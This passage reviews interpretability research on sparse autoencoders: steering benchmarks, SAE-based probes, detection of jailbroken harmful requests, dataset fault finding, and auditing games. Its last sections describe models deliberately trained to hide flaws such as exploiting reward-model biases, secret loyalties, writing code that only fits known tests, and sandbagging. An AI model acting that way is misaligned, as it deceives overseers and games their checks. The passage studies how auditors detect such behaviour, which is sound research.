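Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to SAEs because its descriptions were poor. They labelled latents with tags that users gave their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For example, a latent got the label "baseball" if the share of words in a post on which it was active predicted that tag. They required at least 50 posts per tag and some sign that the latent affected the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches.

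On several forums, steering Gemma-2-9B with these latents scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting. Random latents with their published descriptions did about as badly as in AxBench. (Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it for each concept.)

This is good evidence that some latents have the effect an accurate label describes, but weaker evidence that SAEs can compete with finetuning, because the method selects concepts for which a good latent exists. A user usually starts with a concept and needs a way to steer towards it. The LoRA score also comes from AxBench's more awkward concepts, and LoRA might have done better with the simpler labels, as prompting did. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" that is more useful for research than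 for products.

The baselines can improve too. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), LoRA scored 0.914 at steering Gemma-2-2B towards AxBench's concepts, compared with about 0.64 in the original AxBench study. Another trained method, a shift adapter, scored 0.867. The original study understated what finetuning can do, unless the newer paper's judge gave higher scores for the same quality.

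### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They gave each SAE an auto-interpretability score and an AxBench steering score, then compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ. This is the share of SAE pairs that the two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

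The rank correlation between SAEs' interpretability and their steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE of a pair steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and close to zero among the densest (−0.05).

Many latents barely steer the model, so Wang and colleagues also looked for the ones that do. They amplified each latent and measured how much the probability of the model's most likely next token changed. Keeping only latents with large changes raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because they tested several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the group that steered best.

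After this selection, τ fell to 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability doesn't predict steering among the most useful latents. However, their interpretability score still described the whole SAE, while the steering score now covered only the selected latents. The result therefore shows that an SAE's average interpretability is a poor guide to how well its best latents steer, but not whether the selected latents with accurate descriptions steer better or worse than the others.

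### Probes built from latents

Probing seems a more promising use for SAEs. If each latent stands for one concept, a probe that uses a few latents should need fewer examples and be less affected by misleading data than a probe on raw activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page. They used Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

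Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes improve accuracy for a user who already has five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations. Each SAE probe is a logistic regression fitted to the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differs most between the two classes. They simulated a user who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on validation data, then compared accuracy on new data with and without SAE probes among the options.

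With plenty of balanced data, the user chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder:

- Scarce data: between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- Unbalanced classes: between 5 and 95% of the examples were positive.
- Noisy labels: up to half of the training labels were flipped. Validation labels are unreliable here too, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

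SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any setting. They also did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. One latent identified sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French. The latent was active on the English phrase but not the French one, so "mentions of living rooms" was too broad a description.

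Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues tried to find out why. The Anthropic probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value on the last token. On 60 of the tasks, this change raised the share on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still saw only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore gave them a learned way to combine tokens:

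score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ·v), with a = softmax(xₜ·q)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, q determines each token's weight, and v detects the concept. When this probe was included among the alternatives, the SAE's share of wins fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a forum post about the study, reports that this happened repeatedly, with promising results disappearing once the team found a strong baseline.

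Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a dictionary of a model's true concepts might give a probe only a small advantage, since a linear probe can already find a useful direction from labelled examples. The latents could therefore be meaningful despite these results.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a task that matters for safety. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognise requests with harmful intent, including requests disguised by a jailbreak. The data also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous question contains. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that the probes hadn't seen.

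An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE latent could fit the training data well. Probes with about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activation on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues also suggest that harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, or that the SAE may represent misleading patterns in the data just as well as real ones.

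The linear probe was also nearly perfect, so the experiment could show whether SAEs matched it but not whether they could beat it. Smith and colleagues made SAE research a lower priority, citing their own result, AxBench, the probing study and other work. They still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations. In one study where labelled data was scarce, switching off SAE latents worked better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text. Smith and colleagues consider this a niche case, because the concept is simple and an SAE probably captures it easily.

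### Finding faults in a dataset

SAEs did help Smith and colleagues find a fault in their data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers checked the prompts and found that only the harmless set contained questions. Correcting this probably helped the linear probe too, since the probe could otherwise have learned to rely on question marks.

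Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of human and AI-written text. A latent active mainly on full stops separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, and they confirmed by counting that the AI texts ended in a full stop more often.

Another latent seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset, but its output often didn't match the labels. Many of the sentences labelled grammatical looked wrong. Three language models relabelled 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from 25% of the original labels. The latent did better than logistic regression on the sentences where the labels differed, but its overall accuracy was about the same, so it must have done worse on the rest.

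In these cases the latent's description pointed to a real fault, and people confirmed it by examining the data. But Kantamneni and colleagues could also find the full stops and the wrong labels with logistic regression. For the full stops, they ran the classifier on 2.8 million tokens of other text and saw that it responded most to punctuation. SAEs made the search more convenient, because the latents already had descriptions. Smith and colleagues aren't sure they would have noticed the question marks using linear probes alone.

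### Finding hidden behaviour in a model

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and others try to find it. The trainers know the flaw, so they can check whether a finding is correct. Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with a model that had learned to exploit 52 fictional biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where chocolate didn't belong.

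A researcher using an SAE found the cause in 90 minutes by giving the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and inspecting the active latents. One of them was most active on documents about reward-model biases that the trainers had planted in the training data. Another team with SAEs took 11 hours, and a team without them took 6. A fourth team, which had neither the training data nor the model's weights, did not find it.

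With so few teams, these times are weak evidence about which method is faster. The organisers later found that an ordinary text search for the same sentence also led to a planted document, ranked 20th in the results. The search didn't use the audited model, so the documents can be found without reading the model's hidden knowledge. But the SAE also led to the right latent from examples of the odd behaviour itself, such as a recipe with chocolate, where text search usually failed.

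In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which let them repeat the game thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia, and trained the models not to disclose them. They varied the training to produce 56 models. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

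With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without needing access to activations. In that tool, another language model wrote many openings, which the audited model continued as plain text. SAEs gave little benefit overall.

An SAE clearly helped in one case. On one version of a model that opposes AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose active latents concerned AI governance and criticism of government. Two tools that generated many prompts reached 15 of 16. In another case, the agent didn't use the SAE's clue to the hidden behaviour. The model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that fitted only the known tests. The SAE showed latents for the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. A poor result can therefore reflect how the agent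 used the tool as well as what the tool found.

Latents are harder to interpret when an auditor has no known answer to check against. *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a forum post about models that deliberately underperform, reports that latents for errors, hedging and refusal were more active in those models, but cautions that this quick search may have left too much room for personal interpretation.

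Steering towards honesty reduced the agent's success to 22.3%, well below chat alone. The vector came from pairs of honest and dishonest responses, and it changed what the models wrote. But the steered models often confessed to bad behaviours they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues also built a vector from openings that tend to draw out a confession. Using this vector didn't require assuming that it represented honesty, and it did better than chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours.
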